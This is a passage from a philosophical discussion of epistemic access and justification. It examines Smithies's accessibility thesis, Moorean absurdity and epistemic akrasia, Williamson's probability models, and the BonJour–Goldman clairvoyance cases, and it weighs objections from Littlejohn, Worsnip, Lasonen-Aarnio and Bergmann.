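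This is a reason to want some rule connecting the levels, but a weaker rule would give the same guarantee. In the example with a and b, the constraint fails, yet your evidence never supports a belief of that form. Smithies also objects that some weaker rules permit you to be certain that your confidence is irrational while having no idea whether it is too high or too low. That would be strange, but nobody in the example is in that state. In a, it is 0.95 probable that being 0.95 confident of a is exactly right.

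To exclude the example, one has to object to much milder mismatches, as Skipper does. Skipper's *Does Rationality Demand Higher-Order Certainty?* describes someone who should be 80 percent confident of something, but should also think it 10 percent likely that the right confidence is 60 percent and 90 percent likely that it is 80 percent. This person should think that they are certainly not underconfident but may well be overconfident, which Skipper considers moderately akratic. On Skipper's account, to avoid akrasia altogether, your confidence must equal the average of the levels that might be right, each weighted by its probability of being right. This is one version of the Reflection principle. In situation a, the weighted average is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.905, which is less than 0.95.

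Skipper relies on Adam Elga's result, anticipated by Dov Samet, that the averaging rule can hold without exception only if you should always be certain what confidence is rational. This yields the full constraint, but the argument is then only as strong as the premise that a mismatch of this size is irrational. Most people would agree that it makes no sense to believe it is raining while believing that your evidence is against it. It is much less obvious that the gap between 0.95 and 0.905 is irrational.

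### Certainty about your evidence and about what it supports

The probability of rain depends on what your total evidence is and on how strongly that evidence supports rain. The constraint can accordingly be divided into two demands:

- *Self-evident evidence*: if e is your total evidence, it is certain that e is your total evidence.
- *Self-evident support*: if e supports p to degree n, it is certain that e supports p to degree n.

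If both hold, it is certain that you have e and that e supports p to degree n, so Pr(p) = n. High probability wouldn't be enough, because small uncertainties add up.

The probability of rain depends on your total evidence. To be certain that it is 0.9, you would have to be certain that you have read the forecast and also that you haven't seen the barometer rise, since seeing that would lower the probability.

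Self-evident support can fail even if you know exactly what your evidence is. For example, you may be certain which sentences you have read in an argument about basic income and still be unsure how strongly they support its conclusion. In principle, the constraint could hold despite some uncertainty about your evidence, if each proposition were supported to the same degree by every body of evidence you might have. But such cases are too contrived to make the two demands much easier to meet.

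In the Brains Blog post, Smithies proposes a way that both demands could be met. He imagines that you are in a conscious mental state that gives you justification to believe p. You can know by introspection that you are in that state, and by *a priori* reasoning that anyone in that state has justification to believe p. From these, you can deduce that you have justification to believe p. The state has to include everything relevant in your mental life. For example, a wall's looking red to you normally gives you justification to believe that it is red, but not if you also have evidence that red light is shining on it.

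As it stands, this explanation is about knowledge, but the constraint requires certainty. For self-evident evidence, Smithies appeals to his theory of introspection. Cheng quotes him as holding that some mental states put you in a position to know *with certainty* that you are in them. If your evidence consists entirely of such states, you can be certain that you have each piece of it, but you would still need to be certain that you have no other evidence.

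The relevant work on self-evident support is *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, in which Smithies argues that ideal rationality requires certainty about all logical truths. He contrasts two victims of a deceiving demon. One has a lifetime of illusory experiences and so has false beliefs about the world, but may be perfectly rational. The other believes contradictions because they seem true. It is hard to call this person rational, even though they too believe what seems true to them. Smithies concludes that ideal rationality is compatible with ignorance and error about the world, but not about logic.

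If truths about evidential support have the same status, they also have probability 1. This would follow from the axiom about necessary truths if "necessary" covers whatever ideal *a priori* reasoning can establish conclusively. Smithies thinks his reasons extend beyond logic, but in that paper he argues only for the logical case and leaves principles of epistemology for later work.

Extending the claim from logic to evidence is a large step, because someone who can't tell whether a forecast makes rain 0.9 or 0.89 probable doesn't seem irrational, unlike someone who believes contradictions. Smithies can reply that someone who can't tell the difference is rational by ordinary standards, though still not ideally rational. But then the verdict on the demon's victims, which gave the logical case its intuitive appeal, lends little support to the claim about evidence.

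### Models with a single prior

Many of the models in this debate take self-evident support for granted. They start from one set of prior probabilities, which measure how plausible each possible situation is before you have any evidence. In each situation, your evidence rules out some situations and leaves others open. As in the forecast example, the probability of rain is the share of open situations in which it rains, but here the situations are weighted by their priors. Williamson builds models of this kind and identifies your total evidence with everything you know. Because the priors are the same in every situation, you can be uncertain about which body of evidence you have, but not about what a given body of evidence supports.

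Williamson's simplest example has three situations arranged in a row. For instance, a lamp in fog might be equally likely to be dim, medium or bright. If it is dim or bright, you can rule out only the opposite extreme. If it is medium, you can't rule anything out.

Suppose the lamp is dim. Your evidence then makes it certain that the lamp isn't bright. But your evidence doesn't rule out that the lamp is medium, and if it were medium, the probability that it isn't bright would be only 2/3. So on your evidence, the probability that your evidence makes it certain that the lamp isn't bright is only 1/2. Williamson shows that adding more situations like these can make this second-order probability any fraction between 0 and 1. For example, with one dim situation and 99 medium ones, it is 1/100.

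The lamp case violates the constraint because your evidence leaves open a situation in which you would have different evidence. In a model with a single prior, the constraint requires that **you have the same evidence in every situation that your evidence leaves open**. To prove this, let E be the set of situations that your evidence leaves open, and let x be any member of E. Let F be the set that your evidence would leave open if you were in x. Assume that every situation has a prior probability above 0.

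1. E has probability 1 on your evidence. By the constraint, it is certain that E has probability 1, so this must also be true in x. It can be true in x only if F contains nothing outside E.
2. F has some probability n on your evidence. By the constraint, it is certain that F has probability n, so this too must be true in x. But in x, F has probability 1. So n is 1, and E contains nothing outside F.
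3. E and F are therefore the same set, and you would have the same evidence in x as you have now.

The condition is also sufficient. If your evidence is the same in every open situation, then so are all the probabilities, and their values are certain.

If evidence never rules out the situation you are actually in, the possible situations must then fall into non-overlapping groups, with the same evidence throughout each group. Williamson proves that Reflection requires the same grouping. The lamp case doesn't fit this pattern, and neither does Williamson's better-known case of a quick glance at an unmarked clock, because what you can rule out shifts gradually from one position to the next.

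The JJ principle doesn't require this grouping, even with a single prior. Suppose there are four situations, a1, a2, b1 and b2, with prior weights of 18, 1, 18 and 1. In a1 and a2 your evidence rules out only b1, and in b1 and b2 it rules out only a1. If you are in a1 or a2, the situations your evidence leaves open have a total weight of 20, and a1 and a2 account for 19 of it, so the probability that you are in one of them is 0.95.

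What you have justification to believe depends only on whether you are in an a-situation or a b-situation. With a threshold of 0.9, JJ and the negative thesis therefore hold for every proposition, as in the simpler example. The constraint fails because your evidence in a1 is compatible with your being in b2, where you would have different evidence. Justification is also fallible here. In a2 the probability that you are in a1 is 0.9, so you have justification to believe, falsely, that you are in a1.

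The extra strength of the constraint shows up at the level of certainty. In single-prior models, it is equivalent to JJ and its negative counterpart with the threshold raised to 1. That is, if p is certain, it is certain that p is certain, and if p isn't certain, it is certain that p isn't certain. Williamson points out that in his models, where you know a proposition exactly when it has probability 1, the first condition is the KK principle. JJ can hold when KK fails, but someone who accepts both the constraint and Williamson's account of evidence has to accept KK. Smithies avoids this result by rejecting that account of evidence, since he thinks what you have justification to believe depends only on your conscious experiences and beliefs, not on everything you know.

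## The argument from Moore's paradox and epistemic akrasia

The remark "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining" is absurd, yet it could easily be true. "I believe that it is raining, but it isn't" is absurd in much the same way, although people often believe falsehoods. Moore's paradox, which G. E. Moore noticed, is the puzzle of why you can't sensibly assert such things when they may well be true. Smithies argues for the accessibility thesis from a version of the paradox that concerns justification.

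### From what you can say to what you can believe

Sydney Shoemaker observed that "It's raining, and I don't believe it is" is absurd even as a silent thought. The rules of conversation can't explain this. They might explain why the assertion is absurd, since you let your listeners assume that you believe it's raining and then take this back, but a silent thought has no listeners. Shoemaker therefore starts from belief, and holds that you can't coherently assert what you can't coherently believe. Smithies adds that the irrationality comes from believing both halves of the thought at once, since neither is at fault by itself.

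Hawthorne, Isaacs and Lasonen-Aarnio (2021), in *The Rationality of Epistemic Akrasia*, warn against inferring too quickly that what is absurd to say is irrational to believe. "He's disingenuous, but I would never say so" is strange to say but perfectly sensible to believe. Assertion may also have stricter standards than belief. Some philosophers think that merely suspecting something counts as believing it. On that view, you could sensibly keep a belief while suspecting that it is irrational, for instance if you know an easy way to check. Smithies means something firmer by belief, a disposition to judge the proposition true, and it is harder to deny that akratic beliefs of that kind are absurd.

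Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I don't know that it is raining" is also absurd. Timothy Williamson explains this with a rule that you must not assert or believe something unless you know it. To know the whole sentence, you would have to know each half. But if you know that it is raining, then "I don't know that it is raining" is false, and nobody can know a falsehood. So the rule forbids you to assert or believe the sentence.

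Smithies objects that the rule doesn't cover "It is raining, but it is an open question whether I know that it is." The open-question clause expresses withholding, which isn't a belief. You might know that it is raining and withhold on whether you know it, in which case you believe nothing that you don't know and haven't broken the rule. Smithies is less convincing when he makes the same complaint about "I know that it is raining, but it is an open question whether it is." Knowing requires believing, so if you withhold on whether it is raining, you falsely believe that you know it is, which breaks the rule. Littlejohn (2013) makes a similar point in *A Note Concerning Justification and Access*. But the first example is enough to show that the rule doesn't explain everything.

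If we replace knowledge with justification, we get four thoughts that do most of the work in Smithies's argument:

- It will rain, but I don't have justification to believe that it will.
- It will rain, but it is an open question whether I have justification to believe that it will.
- I have justification to believe that it will rain, but it won't.
- I have justification to believe that it will rain, but it is an open question whether it will.

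Smithies says that these can hardly be more acceptable than the versions about knowledge, because knowledge requires justification. This is right about "It will rain, but I don't have justification to believe that it will", which implies "It will rain, but I don't know that it will" and so must be at least as bad. However, "I have justification to believe that it will rain, but it won't" is weaker than its counterpart about knowledge, which is a contradiction. People often have justification to believe falsehoods. The thought does sound wrong, but the comparison with knowledge gives no extra reason to reject it.

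Someone who has one of these thoughts is epistemically akratic, meaning that they believe something against their own better judgment about what to believe. The term comes from the Greek word for acting against one's better judgment.

### The reductio

Smithies could have argued that the accessibility thesis is the best explanation of why these thoughts are irrational. That would have required him to compare it with every rival explanation, so he offers a reductio instead:

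1. Suppose that the accessibility thesis is false.
2. Then you can have justification for certain pairs of attitudes at the same time.
3. It is irrational to hold these attitudes together, because they add up to a Moorean thought.
4. If it is irrational to hold two attitudes together, you can't have justification for both at the same time.
5. Premises 3 and 4 contradict what follows from the supposition, so the accessibility thesis is true.

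The thesis consists of four conditionals, and Smithies gives the argument for each. Negative infallibility (J¬Jp → ¬Jp) is the simplest. If it failed, you could have justification to believe both that it will rain and that you lack justification to believe that it will. If you held both beliefs, you would be thinking "It will rain, but I don't have justification to believe that it will."

If positive self-intimation (Jp → JJp) failed, you could have justification to believe that it will rain but no justification to believe that you have that justification. Smithies assumes that you always have justification for at least one of belief, disbelief and withholding. So you would have justification either to disbelieve that you have justification to believe it will rain, or to withhold judgment about whether you do. Disbelieving leads to the thought in the previous paragraph, and withholding leads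 to "It will rain, but it is an open question whether I have justification to believe that it will."

If positive infallibility (JJp → Jp) failed for the belief that it will rain, you would have justification to believe that your evidence for rain is good enough, but no justification to believe that it will rain. You would then have justification either to disbelieve that it will rain or to suspend judgment. Either way you would be akratic: "I have justification to believe that it will rain, but it won't", or "I have justification to believe that it will rain, but it is an open question whether it will."

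Negative self-intimation (¬Jp → J¬Jp) takes more work. If it failed, you could lack justification to believe that it will rain and also lack justification to believe that you lack it. You would then have justification to disbelieve or withhold on the rain. You would also have justification to believe that your evidence for rain is good enough, or to withhold on that. This makes four combinations. The two in which you believe that your evidence is good enough are the ones that positive infallibility excludes. The other two are new:

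- It won't rain, but it is an open question whether I have justification to believe that it will.
- It is an open question whether it will rain, and it is an open question whether I have justification to believe that it will.

### Withholding twice

The thought with two open questions is the least obviously absurd, because it sounds like ordinary caution. A juror who has heard confusing testimony might say, "I can't tell whether he did it, and I can't tell whether the evidence is strong enough for me to believe that he did."

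Smithies compares the juror's case to withholding on a question while also withholding on whether you have justification to *withhold*, which he considers unstable. But the juror is wondering whether he has justification to *believe*. The comparison therefore depends on Smithies's assumption that justification to believe excludes justification to withhold. Someone who thinks the evidence can permit both might be unsure whether it permits belief but sure that it permits withholding. Even if the assumption is right, the juror suspects at most that he is being too careful.

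Littlejohn says he agrees with Smithies that the combination is irrational, but he recommends it elsewhere in the same paper. He can think of no reason to accept or reject the claim that the odds in a lottery give him justification to believe that his ticket will lose. So he thinks he should suspend judgment both on whether the ticket will lose and on whether he has justification to believe that it will. It is hard to see what else someone in his position should do.

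If withholding twice is sometimes reasonable, Moore's paradox doesn't support negative self-intimation. This objection doesn't affect the JJ principle, which consists of positive self-intimation and positive infallibility, because the argument for them uses other pairs. But it does threaten the accessibility constraint, which implies negative self-intimation on the threshold view. The constraint would have to be rejected if Littlejohn's attitude to his ticket were the one his evidence supports.

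### Are the other pairs always irrational?

Hawthorne and colleagues deny that akrasia is always irrational. In one of their cases, you are 79 percent confident that the Yankees will reach next year's World Series, and you know that this is how confident you should be. After much thought, you have concluded that 75 percent confidence is enough for belief, but it actually takes 80 percent. You therefore think you ought to believe that the Yankees will get there, but you don't believe it. Your mistake about what counts as belief is innocent, and your state of mind doesn't seem incoherent.

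In another case, the philosopher Peter Unger persuades you that nobody knows anything and that a belief is rational only if you have reasons you know. You conclude that none of your beliefs are rational, but you go on holding them. If you say "It's raining, but it isn't rational for me to believe that", your listeners may think your theory is wrong, but they will understand why you said it.

A defender can reply that the right theory of belief and justification is an *a priori* matter, and that ideally rational people make no mistakes about such matters. The reply is consistent, but it weakens the support for premise 3, because the argument began with our sense that certain thoughts are absurd, and that sense is weaker in these cases.

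Raleigh raises a problem from within Smithies's own view. In his 2019 book, Smithies holds that you always have access to what your evidence supports, but not to whether you have properly based a belief on it. An ideally rational person might have strong but misleading evidence that she reasons badly. Smithies allows that she could then rationally think "p, and my belief that p is not justified", where "justified" means doxastically justified. Yet this sounds just as absurd as the thoughts in the reductio. If the impression of absurdity is wrong here, it is not a very reliable guide to what people can have justification to believe.

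Raleigh imagines a ray that keeps switching someone between ideal and less than ideal rationality without her noticing any difference. On Smithies's view, she should suspend judgment on p at one moment and believe "p, and my belief that p is not justified" at the next, although she can't tell when to switch. This fits badly with the idea that the requirements of rationality are always accessible.

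### Justification that vanishes when you use it

Premise 4 is the step from "you can't rationally hold both attitudes" to "you can't have justification for both." Smithies gives an apparent counterexample. You have excellent evidence that your team will lose, but you know that you can't bring yourself to believe it. So you have justification to believe both that the team will lose and that you don't believe it will. But you can't rationally hold both beliefs, because as soon as you believed that the team would lose, you would no longer have justification for thinking that you don't believe it. Smithies calls this kind of justification "finkish", after a term for dispositions that disappear in the conditions that would trigger them.

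Raleigh argues that you lack justification for the Moorean thought even before you believe it. Your evidence implies that if you believed "My team will lose and I don't believe it", your belief would be false, and Raleigh takes this to be a decisive reason against believing it. This may rule out justification for the conjunction, but premise 4 is about pairs of attitudes, and you still seem to have justification for each half. Raleigh's reason also doesn't apply to "It will rain, but I don't have justification to believe that it will." Believing this wouldn't make it false, because whether you have justification to believe that it will rain doesn't depend on whether you believe it.

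Opponents of the accessibility thesis can try to use the same loophole. Perhaps you can have justification to believe that it will rain and justification to doubt that your evidence is good enough, but lose the justification for your belief once you form the doubt. Michael Bergmann's work on defeaters, by which he means mental states that make a previously justified belief unjustified, suggests how this might happen. Bergmann argues that your belief is unjustified if you believe that it is unjustified or withhold judgment on the question, but that it can be justified if you have no attitude to the question. So doubts about your justification can make your belief unjustified, even though justified belief doesn't require any higher-level support.

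Smithies replies that Bergmann conflates two kinds of defeat. A doxastic defeater makes your belief unjustified, while a propositional defeater removes your justification to believe. Suppose you have a justified belief that it will rain. You then form two unjustified beliefs, that the match will be cancelled if it rains and that the match will go ahead. Your belief about the rain is now unjustified, because you are ignoring a conflict among your beliefs. But you still have justification to believe that it will rain, and the reasonable response is to keep that belief and give up the other two. Smithies thinks an unjustified doubt about your evidence likewise makes your belief unjustified without removing your justification to believe.

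This doesn't settle the case that matters to the opponent, who thinks you can have justification for the doubt too. In Littlejohn's example, a friend is about to throw away a lottery ticket just because the odds are poor, and you start to doubt whether the odds are a good enough reason to believe it will lose. Even if they are, Littlejohn thinks it is now reasonable for you to suspend judgment, and unreasonable to dismiss the doubt without considering it. He sees no reason why such a doubt couldn't be a propositional defeater as well as a doxastic one.

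A better answer for the defender is that the rain case differs from the team case. Your evidence changes when you come to believe that your team will lose, because you have a new belief. But when you come to doubt your evidence for rain, you learn nothing new about the weather or the forecast. If your reasons for doubt didn't defeat your justification before you formed the doubt, it is unclear why they should do so afterwards.

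Bergmann could say that the doubt is only a doxastic defeater. Smithies objects that this leaves the irrationality unexplained, because it doesn't explain why doubting your justification commits you to giving up the belief. He borrows James Pryor's account, on which believing one thing commits you to believing another if having justification for the first would give you justification for the second. On this account, believing that it will rain commits you to believing that you have justification for it because the JJ principle is true. Smithies calls his conclusion provisional, since someone might find another explanation. So although the reductio is deductive, his defence of premise 4 still depends on comparing explanations, which he had hoped to avoid.

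### Littlejohn's case against the argument

Before giving his own explanation, Littlejohn argues that the accessibility thesis can't be the right one. He imagines William, who has studied the arguments about what makes beliefs reasonable and has come to accept a form of pragmatism. On this view, you may believe something when the evidence is evenly balanced, no more evidence is available and the belief would help you. Suppose that pragmatism is false and that justification requires evidence that favours the belief. William could still have good evidence for pragmatism, because philosophers' evidence consists largely of their judgments about cases, which can support different theories for different people. He would then have justification to believe that he has justification for some helpful belief, although he has no justification for the helpful belief itself. This would refute positive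 infallibility, and also negative self-intimation, since nothing in William's evidence suggests that he lacks justification.

Smithies has to say that William's evidence never supported pragmatism, because in *The Unity of Evidence and Coherence* he holds that necessary truths about evidential support are certain on any evidence, as logical truths are. Littlejohn thinks it would be bizarre if evidence could support false theories about other subjects but not about justification.

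He next objects that the Moorean method proves too much. "It is raining, but I don't know that it is" seems as absurd as the thoughts about justification, and so does the open-question version. By the same reductio, you have justification to believe something only if you have justification to believe that you are in a position to know it. If you apply this result repeatedly, you also need justification to believe that you are in a position to know that you are in a position to know it, and so on without end.

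Littlejohn thinks that our imprecise knowledge of distances shows this to be false. Suppose you can see that a page is between 8 and 20 inches from your face, and that you can know it is within a range only if it is at least an inch inside that range. Then you can know that it is between 8 and 20 inches away only if it is between 9 and 19 inches away, and you can know that you know this only if it is between 10 and 18 inches away. Each further level takes another inch off both ends, and by the seventh level no distances are left. If you worked this out, you would know that you can't have seven levels of knowledge, so you would have no justification to believe that you can. By the principle, you would then have no justification to believe that the page is between 8 and 20 inches away, which you plainly know.

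Smithies could answer that it is not irrational to believe "It is raining, but I don't know that it is." But that answer would be awkward for him, because he used such beliefs about knowledge as the model for the corresponding beliefs about justification.

Littlejohn's own explanation starts with an analogy. When you make the children a snack, you may have good enough reason to fill the bowl with ice cream and good enough reason to fill it with pickles, but it would be irrational to intend to do both. So it can be irrational to combine two attitudes even though you have justification for each. The analogy isn't perfect, because you can choose between snacks, whereas Smithies thinks your evidence leaves you no choice between belief and withholding. Littlejohn rejects that assumption too.

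He suggests that the rationality of a belief depends on whether it makes sense from your perspective, given the aim of believing only what you know. If you think you lack justification to believe that it will rain, you think you don't know it will, so it makes no sense for you to believe it. If you think it is an open question whether you have justification, you admit that you can't tell whether your belief meets its aim, and you have no good reason to risk believing it. None of this implies anything about what your evidence supports. Rosa's *Coherence and Knowability* offers a related explanation, on which attitudes are incoherent when they can't all be knowledge.

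Littlejohn's explanation is less successful when someone withholds belief. Someone who withholds on whether it will rain, and on whether they have justification to believe that it will, runs no risk of believing something they don't know, so the aim of knowledge gives them no reason to change their attitudes. This is a problem for Littlejohn if withholding on both questions is irrational, but a point in his favour if the cautious juror has done nothing wrong.

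### Coherence and responding to evidence

If you can have justification for both halves of an akratic pair, perhaps the pair is irrational only because it is incoherent. Worsnip (2018), in *The Conflict of Evidence and Coherence*, argues that believing what your evidence supports and having coherent beliefs are separate requirements, and that they conflict when your evidence misleads you about what it supports, for example because a trusted expert has misjudged it. You then can't follow the evidence without being incoherent. On this view premise 4 is false, because the irrationality we sense in akrasia is incoherence, not a failure to follow the evidence.

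Smithies rejects this separation in *The Unity of Evidence and Coherence* because he thinks evidence never supports incoherent beliefs. He asks what value coherence would have if it required going against the evidence. If coherence is only what Niko Kolodny calls "psychic tidiness", it is hard to see why anyone should care about it. In *Evidence, Coherence and Epistemic Akrasia* (2018), Neta also resists the arguments that evidence and coherence conflict.

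Smithies also finds a problem in Worsnip's account of incoherence. According to Worsnip, beliefs are incoherent when, by the nature of belief, anyone fully aware of holding them would be disposed to revise them. If evidence sometimes supports incoherent beliefs, then the nature of belief would prevent anyone with full self-knowledge from always believing what their evidence supports. Smithies considers this result strange, though Worsnip could accept it.

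The best argument for a separate requirement of coherence compares people who ignore their evidence in different ways. Smithies imagines detectives whose evidence is neutral between murder and suicide. Beth believes it was murder. Carl believes both that it was murder and that it was suicide, although he knows it can't have been both. Neither follows the evidence, but Beth seems to be doing better, and the obvious explanation is that her beliefs are at least coherent. Smithies instead explains the difference by how they tend to reason, since Beth would get an easier case right and Carl wouldn't. He doesn't think Beth would be doing better if her coherence were just a coincidence.

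In *Enkrasia or evidentialism?*, Lasonen-Aarnio argues that evidence can support akratic pairs, in which someone believes something while also believing that the evidence is against it, and that there is no general requirement to avoid them. She still thinks akratic people deserve criticism, because they show a disposition to ignore reasons that are both conclusive and conspicuous. Someone who keeps a belief while thinking that the evidence is against it will usually go wrong, even if the evidence happens to support the belief this time.

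Lasonen-Aarnio also argues that we can't solve the problem by adding a ban on akrasia to our theory of justification. Suppose you may believe p only if p is likely enough and the probability that p isn't likely enough is at most 0.5. Both conditions might be met, with the second probability at only 0.3, while your evidence makes it 0.95 probable that the second probability is above 0.5. The new rule then allows you to believe p, and may also allow you to believe that the rule forbids it. The accessibility constraint avoids this by ruling out uncertainty at every level, but that is a much stronger remedy than the original intuition seemed to call for.

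Smithies's treatment of Beth and Carl makes it harder for him to insist that only the accessibility thesis can explain why akrasia is irrational. If bad reasoning habits can explain why Carl is worse than Beth, they might also explain why an akratic person seems irrational. Smithies can reply that this explanation doesn't cover someone who always believes exactly what her evidence supports. If evidence can support akratic pairs, she will sometimes be akratic, but she has no tendency to ignore her evidence. Smithies would still call her irrational, while Lasonen-Aarnio's view gives us no reason to.

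## The clairvoyant cases, and accepting only half of the principle

Smithies also applies the Moorean argument to Maud and Norman, two imaginary clairvoyants devised by Laurence BonJour. BonJour used such cases against reliabilism in *Externalist Theories of Empirical Knowledge* (1980) and in his 1985 book.

### Maud and Norman

Maud and Norman both have a completely reliable power of clairvoyance. One day each comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City, and neither has any other evidence about where the President is. Maud thinks she is clairvoyant, though she has no reason to, and she has a lot of good scientific evidence that no such power is possible. Norman has no evidence either way about whether clairvoyance is possible or whether he has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes him as simply finding himself with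 the belief, without picturing the President in New York or having any other experience like a perception.

*Supplement to Lectures on BonJour's Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (Hauptli, 2013) describes the clairvoyants BonJour presents before Norman. Samantha has evidence that the President is not where she believes he is. Casper has often tried to confirm his power and failed. A reliabilist can deal with Samantha by requiring that the believer have no good reason to think the belief false, and with Casper and Maud by requiring that the believer have no good reason to think its source unreliable. Norman meets both conditions. If his belief is still unjustified, it must be because he lacks something, not because he is ignoring evidence.

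On the simplest form of reliabilism, a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a reliable process, so Maud and Norman are both justified. Maud would then have justification to believe that the President is in New York and also justification to believe that she lacks that justification. This would refute both negative infallibility (J¬Jp → ¬Jp) and positive self-intimation (Jp → JJp). Norman's case tests only positive self-intimation, because his evidence leaves open whether he has justification.

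BonJour judges that neither belief is justified. Smithies offers an argument for those who don't share this intuition. If Maud's belief were justified, she would have justification to think "The President is in New York, but I don't have justification to believe that." If Norman's belief were justified, he would have justification to think "The President is in New York, but it is an open question whether I have justification to believe that."

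### Goldman's no-undermining condition

Alvin Goldman accepted BonJour's verdict on Maud and revised reliabilism to fit it. Alston explains in *Goldman on Epistemic Justification* that, in Goldman's 1986 theory, a belief is justified only if a right system of rules permits it. A system is right if the processes it permits produce a high enough proportion of true beliefs, which must be more than half. Goldman measures this proportion in "normal worlds", the possible worlds that fit our general beliefs about the actual world.

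He also added a no-undermining condition. Even if the rules permit your belief, it is unjustified if you believe, or have justification to believe, that they don't. Maud's scientific evidence gives her justification to believe that her supposed power is unreliable, and so that the rules don't permit her belief. Her belief is therefore unjustified, even though she refuses to draw this conclusion.

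The condition entails negative infallibility. But Goldman remained an externalist because he rejected self-intimation. On his view, a reliable process can give you justification without giving you any reason to think you have it. That seems to be Norman's situation.

Goldman replied that BonJour had misdescribed the case. If Norman were clairvoyant, he would surely have noticed by now that he had strange beliefs that turned out to be true when he checked them. Since he hasn't, he ought to conclude that he isn't clairvoyant. He therefore has justification to believe that his belief is unreliable, and the no-undermining condition applies to him as it does to Maud.

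Smithies answers that Norman's power may concern only a few matters, such as the President's whereabouts, and may never have operated before. Norman would then have no reason to expect a track record, so the lack of one would not count against his being clairvoyant. Suppose the initial probability that Norman is clairvoyant is 0.5, that a clairvoyant would have noticed signs of the power with probability 0.9, and that someone without the power would notice none. The probability that he is clairvoyant, given that he has noticed no signs, is then 0.05 / 0.55, or about 0.09. But if the power has never had a chance to operate, the absence of signs is equally likely whether or not he is clairvoyant, and the probability stays at 0.5.

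Goldman could still object that having no evidence about a power doesn't make it 0.5 probable that you have it. A belief with no apparent source might come from a guess, a wish or a half-remembered headline, and reliable clairvoyance is only one of many possibilities. If its initial probability is 0.05, Norman has justification to believe that he isn't clairvoyant even on the first occasion.

This reply works for Norman as BonJour describes him, but not for every variant. Suppose Norman knows that experimenters tossed a fair coin to decide what to put in his brain. If it landed heads, they gave him a power that is right 99 percent of the time. If it landed tails, they gave him a device that picks one of fifty cities at random and makes him believe the President is there. The coin landed heads, but nobody has told him. His evidence leaves it entirely open whether his belief comes from a reliable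 process. For a reliabilist, it therefore also leaves open whether he has justification for that belief.

### The ban on justified agnosticism

Smithies presents Goldman with a dilemma about such cases:

1. Either your evidence can leave it open whether you have justification for a belief that is in fact justified, or it can't.
2. If it can, we can describe Norman so that the no-undermining condition doesn't apply to him. Goldman must then say that Norman's belief is justified, and he faces the Moorean thought about the open question.
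3. If it can't, Goldman is committed to a ban on justified agnosticism: if you lack justification to believe that you have justification to believe p, you have justification to believe that you lack it (¬JJp → J¬Jp).
4. Together with infallibility, the ban entails self-intimation, which Goldman rejects.

In step 4, positive self-intimation follows from negative infallibility and the ban. If you have justification to believe p, negative infallibility rules out J¬Jp, so the ban leaves only JJp. Negative self-intimation follows in the same way from positive infallibility and the ban.

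BonJour suspected in 2003 that accepting only part of the internalist requirement might be "an untenable halfway house", and Smithies thinks the dilemma shows that it is.

The argument is valid, but Goldman's condition supplies only negative infallibility, which isn't enough for negative self-intimation. Smithies thinks it natural to accept positive infallibility too, and asks what else could explain the asymmetry. A reliabilist can answer that evidence that a process is unreliable may take away the justification it would have given you, but evidence that it is reliable doesn't make it so. Goldman can therefore resist negative self-intimation. But he has to reject positive self-intimation, because a reliable process needn't provide any evidence of its own reliability.

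Goldman would do better to reject the ban and accept that some people in Norman's position are justified. Smithies objects that this leaves Goldman's theory unmotivated, because it faces the same problems as the simple reliabilism it was supposed to improve on. The objection is too strong, since the theory still gives the right verdict on Maud, whose case most people find clearer.

We also have a natural reason to treat contrary evidence differently from no evidence. In Goldman's 1979 example, which BonJour discusses in connection with reliabilism, Jones's parents falsely tell him that all his memories of a certain period are wrong, but he keeps trusting those memories. He is now unjustified in trusting them, but it doesn't follow that he needed evidence of his memory's reliability before his parents spoke. A defender of JJ will say that Jones had justification to believe that his memories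 justified his beliefs until his parents' testimony removed it. His case fits both views, so we can't use it to choose between them.

### Bergmann's dilemma for access internalism

Michael Bergmann argues in *A Dilemma for Internalism* that intuitions about people like Norman can't support a requirement of access. He reconstructs BonJour's complaint as the Subject's Perspective Objection, on which you can't tell a belief from a stray hunch if you aren't aware of anything it has going for it. From your perspective it would then be an accident if the belief were true, and therefore the belief isn't justified.

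Internalists respond by requiring you to be aware, or able to become aware, of something that contributes to your belief's justification. Bergmann asks whether you must also be aware of it *as* contributing to the justification. If you must, you need a further justified belief about what it contributes, which starts the same regress as BonJour's condition.

If you needn't see how what you are aware of is relevant to your belief, the objection still applies. Suppose Norman feels a slight tingle whenever his power operates but attaches no significance to it. He is aware of something that reliably indicates that his belief is true, yet the belief still seems like a hunch to him. Bergmann concludes that the access requirement either leads to a vicious regress or loses its main motivation.

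In *Why Justification Matters*, Smithies replies that JJ avoids the vicious regress because it requires only propositional justification at each level. To the charge that this weaker requirement is unmotivated, he replies that it still explains why Norman's belief about the President is unjustified. Norman has no justification to believe that he has justification for that belief, so by JJ he has no justification for the belief itself. BonJour had reached the same verdict by accusing Norman of neglecting a duty to reflect critically on his beliefs, but for Smithies it doesn't matter whether Norman reflects, or even whether he is able to. Smithies adds that the role of justification in critical reflection supports JJ independently of intuitions about cases.

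This answers the dilemma but doesn't rescue the Subject's Perspective Objection. A toddler who sees the cat on the sofa may have justification to believe that her evidence is good, but she can't form that belief. If she can't tell her belief from a hunch, the objection counts against her as much as against Norman. Smithies must therefore reject the objection as Bergmann states it and rely on his other arguments. *How Seemings Resolve Bergmann’s Dilemma for Internalism* lists the loss of traditional motivations among the most serious drawbacks of putting less weight on reflective awareness. Smithies loses some of those motivations too, even though he still requires access.

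### Accepting that Norman is justified

An externalist can accept that Norman's belief is justified, and there is a good case for doing so. Hauptli cites Robert Fogelin's observation that most people have no idea how they can tell, without looking, that their legs are slightly apart. Some even believe that we have only five senses, which would rule out the sense they are using. Their beliefs about their legs are neither irrational nor irresponsible, so Fogelin sees no reason to think that we have a duty to reflect on the sources of our beliefs. Zalabardo's *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem* also argues that BonJour's case against externalism depends on a questionable conception of rationality and responsibility.

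This is a better objection to BonJour than to Smithies, who doesn't rely on such a duty. People normally have bodily sensations of where their legs are, and a lifetime of finding that their beliefs about this agree with what they see, but Norman has nothing comparable.

BonJour also has an argument that doesn't mention duties. Suppose Norman believes, on ordinary evidence, that the Attorney General is in Chicago, and has to bet on either this belief or his clairvoyant belief about the President. BonJour says the rational choice is to bet on the Attorney General, even though Norman's clairvoyance is completely reliable. An externalist can reply that rational betting depends on what you have reason to think about your sources, whereas justified belief doesn't. But then a justified belief may be one you shouldn't rely on when something is at stake.

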